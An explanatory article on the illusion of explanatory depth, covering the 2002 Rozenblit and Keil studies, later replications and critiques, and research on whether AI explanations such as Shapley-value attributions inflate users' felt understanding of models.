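# The illusion of explanatory depth and the effect of AI explanations on it

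## Feeling that one understands and being able to predict

The illusion of explanatory depth is people's tendency to believe they understand how something works in more detail than they do. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named it in 2002, after experiments in which people lowered their ratings of their own understanding once they had tried to explain everyday devices. Researchers have since asked whether people who use artificial intelligence (AI) have the same illusion, and whether the explanations that many AI systems attach to their outputs make it worse. An AI explanation is anything a user sees as the reason for a model's output, such as marked-up inputs, scores, examples or text.

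Someone who feels that she understands a model may still be unable to predict its output. For an experiment in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) built a crowd-lending page that displays a risk of default for each loan request, calculated by a machine-learning model. The page shades facts about the borrower red or blue according to whether they pushed the risk up or down. Every explanation starts from 32%, the share of loan requests in their data that ended in default. For one borrower, having three or more dependants lowers the risk by 7 percentage points. A lender who reads this might add a reason of her own, such as that parents are careful with money, and feel that the model makes sense. But she may have no idea what the model will output for the next applicant, who has no dependants and a bad credit record.

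Felt understanding, also called perceived or subjective understanding, is how well a person says they understand something, usually on a rating scale. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) measures something closely related, with questionnaire items such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." Tested understanding is how well the person does on a task that requires the understanding. For AI models, this is often a simulation task, in which the person predicts the model's output for a given input. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) used two versions. In forward simulation, the input is new, such as a lender's next loan applicant. In counterfactual simulation, the person has already seen an input, the model's output and an explanation, and must predict what the model would do if that input were changed, for instance if the same applicant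 had no dependants. The match between felt and tested understanding is called calibration.

### Understanding as an ability

Ylikoski (2009) argues in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* that understanding is an ability, not an experience. A person who understands something knows what depends on what, and can therefore answer questions about what would have happened had something been different, or what will happen if someone changes it. This makes a person's predictions a better test of understanding than their feeling that they understand. The feeling often accompanies the ability, and people easily mistake one for the other. People use the feeling to judge when they know enough and can stop looking, but it is fallible, since they can have it without understanding and can also understand without having it. For the lender, a false feeling of understanding is harmful because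 once she feels she has got the point, she has little reason to look at more cases.

For Ylikoski, though, prediction is only one way to show understanding. People can also show it by controlling or repairing a thing or by explaining it to others, and someone who can do one of these may be unable to do another. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 200 people were told that an AI was sorting curves into two classes. The class depended on whether one short stretch of the curve held a peak or a valley, and coloured shading marked that stretch more or less accurately. Of the 51 people who got fully accurate shading, 23 predicted at least 16 of 20 classifications correctly. Only 12 of those 23 named the right rule; nine named a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Some may have learned to use the shading without grasping the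 rule, or may have grasped it but been unable to put it into words. A good score on a simulation task is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than a score near chance is of its absence, at least when, as here, the person has no outside knowledge to draw on and the test is fair.

### What the user sees

The shaded loan table is a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input feature (each fact the model uses) a number for its contribution to one output. Colouring the parts of the input by these numbers produces a heatmap, often called a saliency map when the input is a photograph. Several methods can calculate the numbers. SHAP, the software Chromik and colleagues used, computes Shapley values, which divide the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the features.

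A counterfactual explanation leaves out the numbers and describes how a different input would have changed the result. For example, it might say that this applicant would have been rated low-risk with a clean credit record. Such an explanation can satisfy European Union law. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that she had a right to an explanation, and that neither a complex formula nor a description of every computing step would be concise and intelligible enough. However, a national court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. Such a statement comes close to answering one of Ylikoski's what-if questions for her.

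A model self-explanation is text in which a language model gives reasons for its own answer, and a reasoning trace is the text it produces before the final answer. Both read like a person's account of their thinking, so readers can easily forget that they may not be faithful, meaning that they may not match the process behind the answer. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats whether such text helps someone predict the model as a narrower question than faithfulness, to be tested on human users and on language models standing in for them.

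Most of these explanations are local, meaning they account for one output. The lender's question about the next applicant is global because it concerns how the model behaves across applicants. No one has given her an explanation of that, so she has to infer it from the cases she has seen. Much of the trouble with AI explanations starts with this inference.

*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) proves that when a model performs well in a sufficiently complex environment, no explanation of its behaviour can be both short and completely faithful. Giving a lender the whole model would therefore give her too much to read quickly, while any summary she could read in ten minutes will leave something out. What the summary omits therefore matters a good deal.

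### What a Shapley value leaves out

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. The textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* gives the recipe for models. Reveal the features one at a time, note how far each one moves the expected prediction, do this for every possible order, and average the results for each feature. The values then always add up:

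average prediction + sum of the Shapley values = this prediction

An invented loan model uses two yes-or-no features, a past missed payment and a temporary job. Half of applicants have a missed payment, half have a temporary job, and the two are unrelated, so a quarter have both. The model predicts a 62% risk of default for applicants with both and 22% for everyone else, which makes the average prediction 32%.

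The 62% prediction for an applicant with both a missed payment and a temporary job can be explained by revealing one feature at a time. The expected prediction is 32% before either is known. Revealing the missed payment raises it by 10 points to 42%, which is halfway between 22% and 62% because the job is still unknown. Revealing the temporary job then raises it by 20 points to 62%. In the opposite order, the job adds 10 points and the missed payment adds 20. Averaged over the two orders, each feature adds 15 points, and 32 + 15 + 15 = 62.

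The arithmetic is right, but the display shows two separate cells of +15 and omits the one interesting fact about this model, that it reacts only to the combination of features. A second model, which starts at 2% and adds 30 points for each feature, produces the same display.

| Applicant | Model that reacts only to the combination | Model that adds the features up |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment and temporary job | 62% | 62% |
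| Missed payment only | 22% | 32% |
| Temporary job only | 22% | 32% |
| Neither | 22% | 2% |
| Average | 32% | 32% |
| Explanation for the applicant with both | 32 + 15 + 15 | 32 + 15 + 15 |

Suppose someone asks the lender what the model would predict if this applicant had never missed a payment. She would naturally subtract the 15 points and answer 47%, which neither model ever outputs. She has read the 15 points as the effect of removing the missed payment, but they measure a distance from the average applicant. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) describes this sort of error in general terms, as users inferring information that an explanation does not provide, and names the illusion of explanatory depth as the main bias behind it.

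No single explanation reveals the interaction, but a patient reader could detect it by comparing explanations for different applicants. In the model that reacts to the combination, a temporary job contributes +15 for an applicant with both features but only +5 for an applicant with a temporary job alone. In the adding model, it contributes +15 every time. This comparison is feasible with two features but difficult with seven, as in the model of Chromik and colleagues.

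*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the same problem arises more generally, for methods that share two properties, both of which SHAP has. The attributions sum to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, and where features do not interact, each feature gets the attribution it would get on its own. For such methods, there are uncountably many pairs of models that have the same attribution but behave arbitrarily differently when someone changes a feature. A user therefore cannot infer from a positive value that raising the feature raises the output, or from a zero that the feature makes no difference. The theorem assumes a reasonably rich class of models, such as neural networks, and a user who has only the attribution. For linear models, most methods give the right answer. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding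 which question needs answering, then running the model many times on changed inputs.

Designers can also include interactions in the explanation. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) introduced a display that separates each feature's own effect from its joint effects with others. For the applicant above, it would show 10 for the missed payment, 10 for the job and 10 for the combination. For the adding model it would show 15, 15 and 0, so the two models' explanations would no longer look alike. However, Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024) point out in *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* that an explanation covering every subset of features grows exponentially with the number of features. Seven features already have 127 non-empty subsets. To keep explanations shorter, they group only the features that interact significantly.

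### Three claims and the comparisons they need

It takes experiments, not arithmetic like this, to establish that real users are fooled. The literature on such experiments tends to conflate three claims that need different evidence: that users overestimate their understanding, that explanations make users feel they understand more, and that explanations do not improve users' performance on tests of understanding.

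Showing that people overestimate their understanding requires measuring both their feeling of understanding and their ability to predict in the same people, but it doesn't require a comparison group. The two measures use different units, so a rating of 5 out of 7 can't be compared directly with 12 correct answers. Experimenters address this by having people rate themselves again after a test or state their confidence in each answer. The results of Baer and colleagues suggest overestimation. In the two groups whose shading was least accurate, people predicted 54% and 53% of cases correctly, where guessing would give 50%, yet 40% and 37% of them agreed that they understood how the AI worked. But every group in that experiment had an explanation, so the shading may have produced this confidence, or people may have had it already.

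To find out whether explanations raise felt understanding, an experimenter needs a comparison group that sees the same inputs and outputs for the same length of time without explanations. Everyone must rate their understanding, but no one has to take a test. The need for equal time is easy to overlook. For example, someone who studies a table without explanations and then one with explanations has also had longer to get used to the model by the time they see the second table.

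Showing that explanations do not raise tested understanding requires comparing test scores with and without explanations, and the test has to be designed carefully. Hase and Bansal had people study examples of a model's behaviour, predict its outputs on new inputs, study the same examples again with explanations, and predict once more. They kept the test items separate from the explained examples, because many explanations give the output away. They also balanced the test items between the model's correct and incorrect outputs. Otherwise, for example, a lender who knew a lot about borrowers but nothing about the model would score well by predicting who defaults. A remaining weakness is that people study the examples twice, so practice could account for some of any gain. A separate group that studied the examples twice without explanations would show how much.

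To show that an explanation doesn't improve people's predictions, a study also has to rule out an improvement large enough to matter. Baer and colleagues were looking for losses of accuracy, but their results show the difference between ruling out an effect and failing to detect one. When they reduced the accuracy of the shading from 100% to 85%, people's predictions got 6.6 points worse, with a confidence interval from 14.8 points worse to 1.7 points better, and they rightly called this inconclusive. Between 70% and 55%, the drop was 1.9 points, and they could rule out a drop of 10 points or more. Small studies that report no significant benefit from an explanation are often closer to the inconclusive case.

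The strongest criticism of AI explanations is that they amplify the illusion of explanatory depth, meaning that they raise felt understanding by more than they raise tested understanding, compared with no explanation. To show this, a study must measure both felt and tested understanding, each with and without the explanation. Even a useful explanation can amplify the illusion, since people may learn something but believe they have learned much more. A wide gap between felt and tested understanding does not show amplification if the gap was just as wide before the explanation.

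Schuff and colleagues asked 200 people to rate how predictable a model was and to predict its behaviour. The model classified the sentiment of text, and the experimenters varied both the explanations and how random the model was. Explanations changed how predictable people found the model but did not change how accurate their predictions were. The ratings did help to identify who would predict correctly. However, when the experimenters made the model more random, people predicted it less well but did not feel less able to predict it.

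## The 2002 experiments on zippers, locks and other devices

Rozenblit and Keil's *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002) reports twelve studies. In the first six, they demonstrated the illusion for knowledge of how things work. In Studies 7 to 10, they tested other kinds of knowledge for comparison, and in the last two they looked for the illusion's causes.

### The rating procedure

Participants first learned to use a 7-point scale. The experimenters used the example of a crossbow to show them what shallow, partial and deep understanding would look like, so that a 4 would mean roughly the same thing to everyone. Participants then rated how well they understood 48 items, including piano keys, speedometers, flush toilets, cylinder locks and helicopters.

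The remaining steps dealt with only four of the 48 items. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the writing task as a step-by-step explanation in which a causal chain had to connect the steps, so listing the parts of a helicopter was not enough. After writing, participants rated themselves a second time. They gave a third rating after answering a diagnostic question that they could get right only if they understood the mechanism, and a fourth after reading a short expert explanation.

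According to Ylikoski, the later ratings were about what the person had known at the start. This matters most for the last rating, which came after reading an expert's account of the device. Someone who has just read such an account of a speedometer probably understands speedometers better than ever, and her rating might go up if the experimenters asked about her current understanding. Because they asked how well she had understood speedometers before, she could compare her earlier understanding with the expert's account.

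Comparing two ratings by the same person avoids the problem of units, but the main result is therefore a change in how well participants feel they understand. The diagnostic question tests understanding, but mainly serves to show participants what they don't know.

### What a 1, a 4 and a 7 would require

The modern cylinder lock can illustrate the scale. It is based on a design that the American inventor Linus Yale made in 1848, which used the same principle as an ancient Egyptian lock, according to the Spurlock Museum's *Introduction to Locks and Keys*. The levels below are an illustration, not Rozenblit and Keil's own scoring.

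Someone at level 1 knows that only the right key turns the lock, but knows nothing about how the lock works.

Someone at level 4 knows that a lock contains a row of pins, that springs press on them, and that the notches in the key push the pins up to let the lock turn. This is correct but incomplete. It sounds as though the key only has to push the pins out of the way. If that were so, a key with no notches, which pushes every pin as high as it will go, should open any lock.

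Someone whose understanding of a cylinder lock rates a 7 can explain why only the right key turns it. The fixed body of the lock contains a smaller cylinder, the plug, which has the keyhole in it and has to rotate. A row of holes runs from the body down into the plug, and each hole holds two pins, one on top of the other, with a spring above them. When there is no key in the lock, the upper pins sit partly in the body and partly in the plug, which stops the plug from turning. Each notch in the key lifts its pair of pins by a certain amount. The right key lifts every pair so that the point where the two pins meet is level with the edge of the plug. No pin then crosses the edge, so the plug can turn and move the bolt.

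This person can also answer what-if questions. If a notch is too deep, the upper pin stays partly in the plug, and if it is too shallow, the lower pin rises into the body. Either pin blocks the plug, so a key with one wrong notch won't turn. With five pairs of pins and six possible depths for each notch, there are 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 7,776 different keys, and each additional pair multiplies that number by six.

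A good diagnostic question would be how to open the lock without its key. Someone at level 4 may have been satisfied with her explanation and still have no idea where to begin. Someone at level 7 can work out that the pins have to reach the right heights but don't have to get there at the same time. A lock-picker turns the plug gently, and because the holes never line up perfectly, one pair of pins jams before the others. The lock-picker lifts that pair until it sets, then moves on to the next.

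### How far the ratings fell

Ylikoski reports that, across several studies, ratings dropped strongly at each re-rating and participants were often shocked by their own ignorance. Skeptophilia's *The illusion of understanding* (2015), a blog post about the paper, says people rated their understanding lower once they had seen the correct explanation. It omits the first drop, which came when participants had only tried to explain the device themselves and had not yet read anything about it.

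Gaviria and Corredor cite an effect size (Cohen's *d*) of 0.49, which other researchers had calculated from the means and standard deviations in Studies 2 and 3. This is a moderate effect, with the average first and later ratings about half a standard deviation apart. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen first rating will be higher than a randomly chosen later one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. An experimenter comparing two separate groups would need 64 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size. Rozenblit and Keil could detect it more easily because they compared each person's later ratings with that person's first ones.

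The first participants were Yale students, but the drop also appeared in a younger group and in a less educated one, according to Skeptophilia. More education may not remove the illusion. Gaviria and Corredor cite a later finding by Fisher and Keil that university graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, though not everyday matters such as how WiFi works.

Another possibility is that people gave careless or boastful first ratings because they did not expect anyone to check. To test this, Rozenblit and Keil warned one group in advance that it would have to explain the items. The drop in that group was smaller but still statistically significant. Careless or boastful first ratings therefore probably explain some of the original drop, but they do not explain all of it.

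### Facts, procedures and stories

Psychologists have plenty of evidence that people overrate their own knowledge and skills, so Rozenblit and Keil tested whether the illusion of explanatory depth was just another case of this general overconfidence. They used the same kind of procedure with knowledge that isn't explanatory. They asked about facts, such as the capitals of countries, about procedures, such as cooking pasta or making an international phone call, and about narratives, such as the plots of films.

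According to *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011), people's ratings of their own knowledge fell much less for facts and narratives than for devices, and did not fall for procedures. Ylikoski describes the ratings for all three as quite well calibrated. This goes slightly too far for facts, because ratings of knowledge of capitals did fall, though much less than ratings for devices. Ratings for natural phenomena such as tides and rainbows followed the same pattern as those for devices. The illusion therefore seems strongest when a person has to explain how one thing causes another, whether or not the object is man-made or mechanical.

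The argument against general overconfidence rests on comparing how far ratings fall for devices and for capitals. Suppose, hypothetically, that they fall by 1 point for devices and by 0.3 for capitals. General overconfidence, boredom, or a wish to seem modest when questioned should make both ratings fall, so together these could account for a fall of about 0.3. The other 0.7 must come from something that affects explanations more than capitals. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* relies on the same reasoning when it treats the exceptions as what distinguishes the illusion from general overconfidence.

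Ignorance alone would not produce this pattern. Someone who rates her knowledge of capitals a 2 and then names hardly any has little reason to lower her rating afterwards. The difference lies in how accurately people judge their own knowledge, and it may have a simple cause. People can try to recall a few capitals before giving a rating, which is more or less the test itself, but they don't work through how a helicopter flies in the second or two it takes to circle a number. The illusion would then depend partly on how easily people can check what they know, which is close to one of the causes that Rozenblit and Keil proposed, and it would still be distinct from general overconfidence.

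Ylikoski also relates the experiments to a dispute in philosophy. J. D. Trout had argued in 2002 that the sense of understanding is unreliable because overconfidence distorts it, but he cited no studies of explanation. Other researchers had by then criticised the evidence for a general overconfidence bias on theoretical and methodological grounds. If they are right, their criticism undermines Trout's argument but not Rozenblit and Keil's, which never assumed that people are overconfident in general and rests on experiments that do not depend on the criticised methods.

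### Children

In *Knowing the Limits of One's Understanding* (2004), Candice Mills and Frank Keil looked for the same pattern in children. Children in kindergarten, second grade and fourth grade judged how well they understood mechanical devices, explained them, and judged again. A second study did the same with procedures. Second and fourth graders clearly had the illusion for devices. After trying to explain one, they recognised that their first judgement had been too high. The illusion did not occur for procedures. The contrast that Rozenblit and Keil found in adults is therefore present by the early school years.

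The kindergartners showed no such clear illusion, but they may not have judged their own understanding any more accurately. A child lowers her rating only if she notices that something is missing from her explanation, and a five-year-old who says that a toaster works by getting hot may be happy with that answer. The procedure can therefore miss the illusion in the people who have it most strongly.

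### Drawing a bicycle

In *The science of cycology* (2006), Lawson tested people on bicycles, using questions with right and wrong answers so that the results didn't depend on what people noticed. Even among the participants who rarely or never cycled, 97% had learned to ride a bicycle and 45% owned one.

In the first experiment, 81 non-experts, mostly psychology students, prospective students and their parents, rated their knowledge of how bicycles work from 1 to 7. They then had to add the pedals, the chain and the missing parts of the frame to a sketch of a bicycle. Lawson counted only errors that would seriously impair a real bicycle. Some people drew a frame that joined the front wheel to the back wheel, which would make steering impossible. More than a third got the chain wrong, most often by running it round both wheels, so that it would have to stretch whenever the rider turned. To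 rule out poor drawing as the cause, Lawson also had everyone pick the correct frame, pedals and chain from sets of four pictures. They did almost as badly. At the end they rated their knowledge again.

| Group | People | At least one drawing error | At least one wrong picture | Rating before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 81 | 44% | 40% | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Non-experts told to think about function | 94 | 60% | 55% | 4.2 | 4.0 |
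| Cycling experts | 68 | 9% | 13% | 5.4 | 5.6 |

Before the second group started, Lawson told them that wobbly lines didn't matter and asked them to think about what the pedals and chain do and how a bicycle steers. This didn't help. The second group made more errors than the first, largely because it contained more women, who made about three times as many errors as men in both groups. The experts, most of whom cycled at least once a week, did well, so the task was not confusing. Another 58 non-experts could look at a real bicycle while they worked, and only 16% of them made a drawing error. Many people who see bicycles every day do not remember details that they could find by looking at one.

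It is harder to say whether these people also overestimated their knowledge. A 4 on the lock scale required having the main parts in roughly the right relation, and for a bicycle that would surely include a chain that drives the back wheel. An average of 4.6 therefore looks too high for a group in which 44% drew a bicycle that wouldn't work properly. But the average can mislead, because people who gave themselves lower ratings tended to make more errors. The correlation between first ratings and number of errors was −0.43 in the first group and −0.36 in the second. Squaring these correlations shows that the ratings account for 18% and 13% of the variation in errors, so people had only a limited sense of how much they knew.

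The second ratings are more surprising, because the average fell by only 0.1 in one group and 0.2 in the other, and neither fall was statistically significant. Yet several participants remarked on how little they turned out to know, and one wrote, "I think I know less than I thought." Lawson's participants had not had to write out a causal chain or read an expert's account before rating themselves again. Someone who draws the chain around both wheels, and then picks the picture that shows it there, may finish the test without seeing any evidence that she is wrong.

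## Replications, and what the drop in ratings measures

Lawson's participants hardly lowered their ratings after drawing bicycles, but in many later experiments people lowered theirs after writing out an explanation. Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* lists such drops for mental disorders (Zeveney and Marsh, 2016) and for historical and economic issues (Gaviria and Corredor, 2021). The size of the drop depends a good deal on the item. In *Perceptions of Explanation Completeness Help Decrease Knowledge Overestimation*, Wilson and Marsh (2023) had 51 people explain five devices. Ratings fell significantly for four of them, with effect sizes from *d* = 0.37 for a can opener to *d* = 0.83 for a car's ignition system.

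Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, tested whether feeling powerful makes the illusion worse. They filed plans for three studies before collecting data (preregistration). The studies included 607 people, most of whom rated and explained devices such as zippers and toilets. Power made very little difference (*r* = 0.07), but ratings for devices fell in every study. Körner and colleagues reported an overall effect size of *r* = 0.36 for the drop, which is medium to large by the usual conventions. That figure reflects how consistently people lowered their ratings. The change itself was modest, between about 0.25 and 0.40 points on the 7-point scale. In the two larger studies, this was roughly 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations, compared with 0.49 in the 2002 experiments.

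### Explaining a policy

Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, applied the procedure to political policies. They suspected that people hold extreme views on complicated policies partly because they think they know how the policies work. In their first experiment, 198 Americans rated their understanding of six policies, including a flat tax, a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions and a higher retirement age. After they explained how two of the policies would work, their average rating fell from 3.82 to 3.45 out of 7.

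Participants also rated how strongly they opposed or favoured each policy, from 1 to 7. Fernbach and colleagues measured extremity as the distance from the midpoint, so a 1 and a 7 both count as 3, and a 4 counts as 0. Among the 87 people who gave their position before and after explaining, average extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28. These people might have felt obliged to sound more moderate after a poor explanation, so another 111 gave their position only afterwards. Their average was 1.19, which is also lower than 1.41, though the difference only just reached statistical significance.

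The second experiment tested whether the effect requires explaining how a policy works or whether any hard thinking about the policy is enough. Of 112 people, 47 explained how policies work and 65 listed reasons for their own positions. Someone can give a reason without understanding the mechanism, for example by opposing a flat tax as unfair without knowing how it would affect government revenue. Ratings of understanding fell more among those who explained mechanisms than among those who listed reasons, whose ratings fell slightly, mainly because some of them could not think of any reasons. Positions became more moderate after people explained mechanisms and did not change after they listed reasons, but the difference between the groups was again borderline.

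In the third experiment, 92 people did one of the two tasks and then received a 20-cent bonus, which they could keep, turn down, or donate to a group campaigning for or against the policy. Among people with the strongest views, those who had listed reasons were more likely to donate than those who had explained the mechanism. Fernbach and colleagues concluded that explaining had weakened people's commitment. But the experiment had no group that did neither task, so listing reasons may instead have made people more willing to donate.

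Crawford and Ruscio repeated the second and third experiments in 2021, with preregistered plans and much larger samples. They compared explaining mechanisms with listing reasons in samples of 306 and 405 people, and ran the donation experiment with another 343. People again rated their understanding lower after explaining a mechanism, but their positions did not become significantly more moderate, and none of the other key effects was significant. Crawford and Ruscio also ran a "small telescopes" analysis, which tests whether an effect is too small for the original sample to have had much chance of detecting it. Only one effect was large enough to pass. Justifying a belief did strengthen it, however, so the people who listed reasons may have produced the original donation result, if it was real.

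Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024), in *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, found that citizens took more extreme positions when they put their understanding of a policy into words. FORRT, an open-science organisation that catalogues replications, lists the study as a failed replication. Voelkel, Brandt and Colombo, in *I Know That I Know Nothing*, hoped that puncturing the illusion would make people less prejudiced against those who disagree with them. Their first preregistered experiment, with 296 people, did not support this.

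There is good evidence that explaining a policy lowers people's sense that they understand it, but little evidence that doing so moderates their attitudes. A person may discover that she can't explain a flat tax and still oppose it just as strongly, because her opposition never depended on knowing how it works.

### Explaining a zipper and doubting snow

In three preregistered experiments for *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (2023), Ethan Meyers and colleagues asked people to rate their understanding of six things, explain one assigned at random, and then rate all six again. Ratings fell for the thing people had explained and also for the other five. The usual account of the drop is that someone who tries to explain a zipper discovers what she doesn't know about zippers, but that would give her no reason to think less of her knowledge of snow.

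In the second and third experiments, a control group copied out a paragraph describing a bedroom instead of explaining anything. They had to type the paragraph because it came as an image. It was about as long as a typical explanation, so both groups spent some time writing between their two ratings.

| Experiment | Things people rated | Drop for the thing explained | Drop for the other things | Drop in the copying group |
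|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Six devices | 0.39 | 0.54 | No such group |
| 2 | Six devices | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 3 | Two devices, two natural phenomena, two political topics | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

In the second experiment, the ratings of people who had only copied a description of a bedroom fell about half as far as the explainers' ratings, even though copying it should not teach anyone that they don't understand zippers. Without this control group, an experimenter would attribute the whole drop to explaining. In the third experiment, ratings for the thing people had explained fell only 0.06 points more than the copying group's ratings.

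The table may suggest that explaining something changes people's confidence about other things more than their confidence about the thing they explained. Meyers and colleagues caution against this conclusion because the pattern varied from item to item. Another worry is that fewer people finished the explaining task than the copying task, so the remaining explainers may have been unusually reflective. Meyers and colleagues reply that dropout was more uneven in the third experiment than in the second, but the effects were smaller.

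Wilson found the same transfer with a different procedure. Sixty-nine students rated how well they understood twelve household devices, then explained six of them, rating each one again right after explaining it. They rated the other six again at the end. Ratings fell for both sets, but they fell further for the devices the students had not explained. However, students always rated those devices last, after six attempts at explaining. If each attempt lowers confidence a little more, the order alone could produce the difference. Wilson also had no group that explained nothing, so some of the drop for both sets may come from rating the same devices twice.

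In the doctoral thesis *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, Meyers (2024) proposes that failing to explain something has two effects. It shows a person the gaps in her knowledge of that thing, and it temporarily makes her feel less knowledgeable about most other things. To separate these effects, Meyers used ChatGPT to score the quality of people's explanations. The more a person's first rating exceeded the quality of her explanation, the further her rating of that item fell. The drop for items she had not explained showed no such relationship.

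Wilson's results fit this account. In both experiments, the less complete students thought their explanation of a device was, the more they lowered their rating of how well they understood it. The number of causal links in the explanation, as counted by research assistants, reliably predicted this drop in only one experiment. The quality of students' explanations did not predict how far they lowered their ratings for other devices.

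Other results in the thesis are harder to explain as people discovering gaps in their knowledge. Ratings fell for the plots of familiar films, which had seemed largely unaffected in 2002, but not for common procedures. When Meyers added procedures to the design that had previously produced the illusion, the illusion disappeared entirely. If failing to explain a zipper shows people a gap in what they know about zippers, the other items on the list shouldn't matter. In an unpublished 2015 manuscript that Meyers and colleagues discuss, Roeder and Nelson found that explaining how to boil an egg could lower people's ratings of how well they understood other things. Most people know how to boil an egg, so those ratings probably didn't fall because people had discovered their ignorance.

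### Other reasons for a rating to fall

Regression to the mean occurs when people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a less extreme one the next time. Suppose that 100 people all have a felt understanding of 4, but each of them circles a 3 or a 5 at random. The first time, 50 people circle 5 and 50 circle 3. The second time, half of each group switches, so the average of those who first circled 5 falls to 4 and the average of those who first circled 3 rises to 4, although nobody's felt understanding has changed. The average of all 100 people is 4 both times.

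Regression to the mean would produce a drop without any illusion if an experimenter selected only people with high first ratings, or only the devices that each person had rated highly. But it does not lower the average of a whole group that rates items the experimenter chose in advance, so it is a poor explanation of the average drops that Körner and colleagues, Fernbach and colleagues, and Meyers and colleagues found.

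Wilson rejects regression for a different reason. In a second experiment, 133 students explained six devices and came back 7 to 10 days later. Their ratings of these devices had risen slightly since the end of the first session but were still well below the original ratings. Wilson argues that regression would have brought the ratings back up, but it would have left them low. In the example, the people who first circled 5 average 4 the second time, and they would also average 4 a week later.

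The persistence of the drop is still informative, because passing embarrassment at a bad explanation would probably have worn off within a week. Wilson told the students to rate their current understanding, not to recall their earlier ratings, though some may have remembered those ratings and wanted to be consistent.

Wilson also added six new devices in the second session, including a humidifier and an air conditioner. Students rated their understanding of the new devices they were about to explain at 2.91 on average, which was not significantly different from the 3.13 they gave devices they had explained a week earlier. Wilson takes this as a sign that their doubts had spread to devices they had not yet considered. But no one had rated the new devices in the first session, so they may have been harder to understand.

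Regression is a more serious problem for the correlation that Meyers found using ChatGPT's scores. Suppose that all 100 people in the example write an explanation that deserves a 4. Those who first circled 5 overrated themselves by one point, and their ratings then fall by one point on average. Those who first circled 3 underrated themselves by one point, and their ratings rise by one point on average. The people who overrated themselves most therefore show the largest drop, even though no one has discovered anything about their own understanding. Some of the correlation may have arisen this way, because both numbers Meyers compared depend on the first rating.

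People also tend to give higher answers the first time they rate something subjective than when they rate it again. Unlike regression, this initial elevation can make a whole group's average fall from the first rating to the next, and it may partly explain why ratings fell in the copying group.

Ratings may also drop because people change their minds about what "understanding" means. Before explaining how a zipper works, they may think they are being asked whether they are familiar with zippers. Afterwards, they know that the experimenter wanted a causal chain. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz tested this possibility, as did Meyers and colleagues, who in their second experiment told people from the start to rate how well they could state how each step causes the next. The drop for the explained device hardly changed, at 0.36 points instead of 0.39, so a change in the meaning of the scale is unlikely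 to account for much of it. But the first ratings of the same six devices averaged about 3.5, compared with 3.99 in the first experiment. Clearer instructions may therefore have lowered ratings at least as much as trying to explain a device did, though this comparison is only suggestive because the two experiments used different people.

People may also lower their ratings because they think the experimenter expects it. Someone who has just written a poor explanation of a zipper may assume that being asked to rate her understanding again means she should lower her rating. The copying group also rated everything twice, but they had not written anything that made them look ignorant, so comparing the groups removes only some of this pressure.

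Meyers and colleagues doubt that compliance explains their results. In the third experiment, people who explained speedometers or snow then rated their understanding of that topic higher and their understanding of everything else lower. People who were only trying to oblige the experimenter should have lowered all their ratings alike. However, the 119 participants were split across six topics, so only about 20 people explained each one, and a small average rise in a group that size could be chance.

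A stronger test would compare people who rate their understanding only before explaining with others who rate it only afterwards. Fernbach and colleagues made this kind of comparison for people's positions on policies, but they had everyone rate their understanding twice. Meyers and colleagues acknowledge that people might not give lower ratings to a topic they first rated after explaining something else.

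### The distance from actual understanding

Even if the whole drop came from people discovering gaps in their knowledge, it would not show how large those gaps were. Someone who rates herself a 6, knows enough for a 2, and lowers her rating to 5 is still three points too high. Someone who correctly rates herself a 3 and then lowers her rating to 2 has dropped by the same amount but become less accurate.

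Körner and colleagues had five trained judges score participants' explanations on the same 7-point scale that participants used to rate themselves. In the first two studies, they made some participants feel powerful by having them imagine choosing a flatmate or an employee. Others imagined applying for a room or a job they badly needed. The third study measured power with a questionnaire instead.

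| People who explained devices | First rating | Second rating | Judges' score | Drop | First rating minus judges' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, choosing a flatmate | 2.61 | 2.10 | 2.14 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Study 1, needing a room | 2.53 | 2.33 | 2.53 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Study 2, choosing an employee | 3.33 | 3.13 | 3.41 | 0.20 | −0.08 |
| Study 2, needing a job | 3.45 | 3.14 | 3.54 | 0.31 | −0.09 |
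| Study 3, everyone | 4.22 | 3.82 | 2.92 | 0.40 | 1.30 |

Only the people who imagined choosing a flatmate behaved as the usual account suggests, starting with ratings that were too high and lowering them to almost exactly the judges' score. In Study 2, people's first ratings were already slightly below the judges' scores, so lowering them made the match worse. In Study 3, people lowered their ratings by 0.40 points but were still 0.90 points above the judges' score. Their drop was only 0.09 points larger than the drop among people who imagined needing a job, although the people in Study 3 had greatly overrated their explanations and those who imagined needing a job had not overrated theirs at all.

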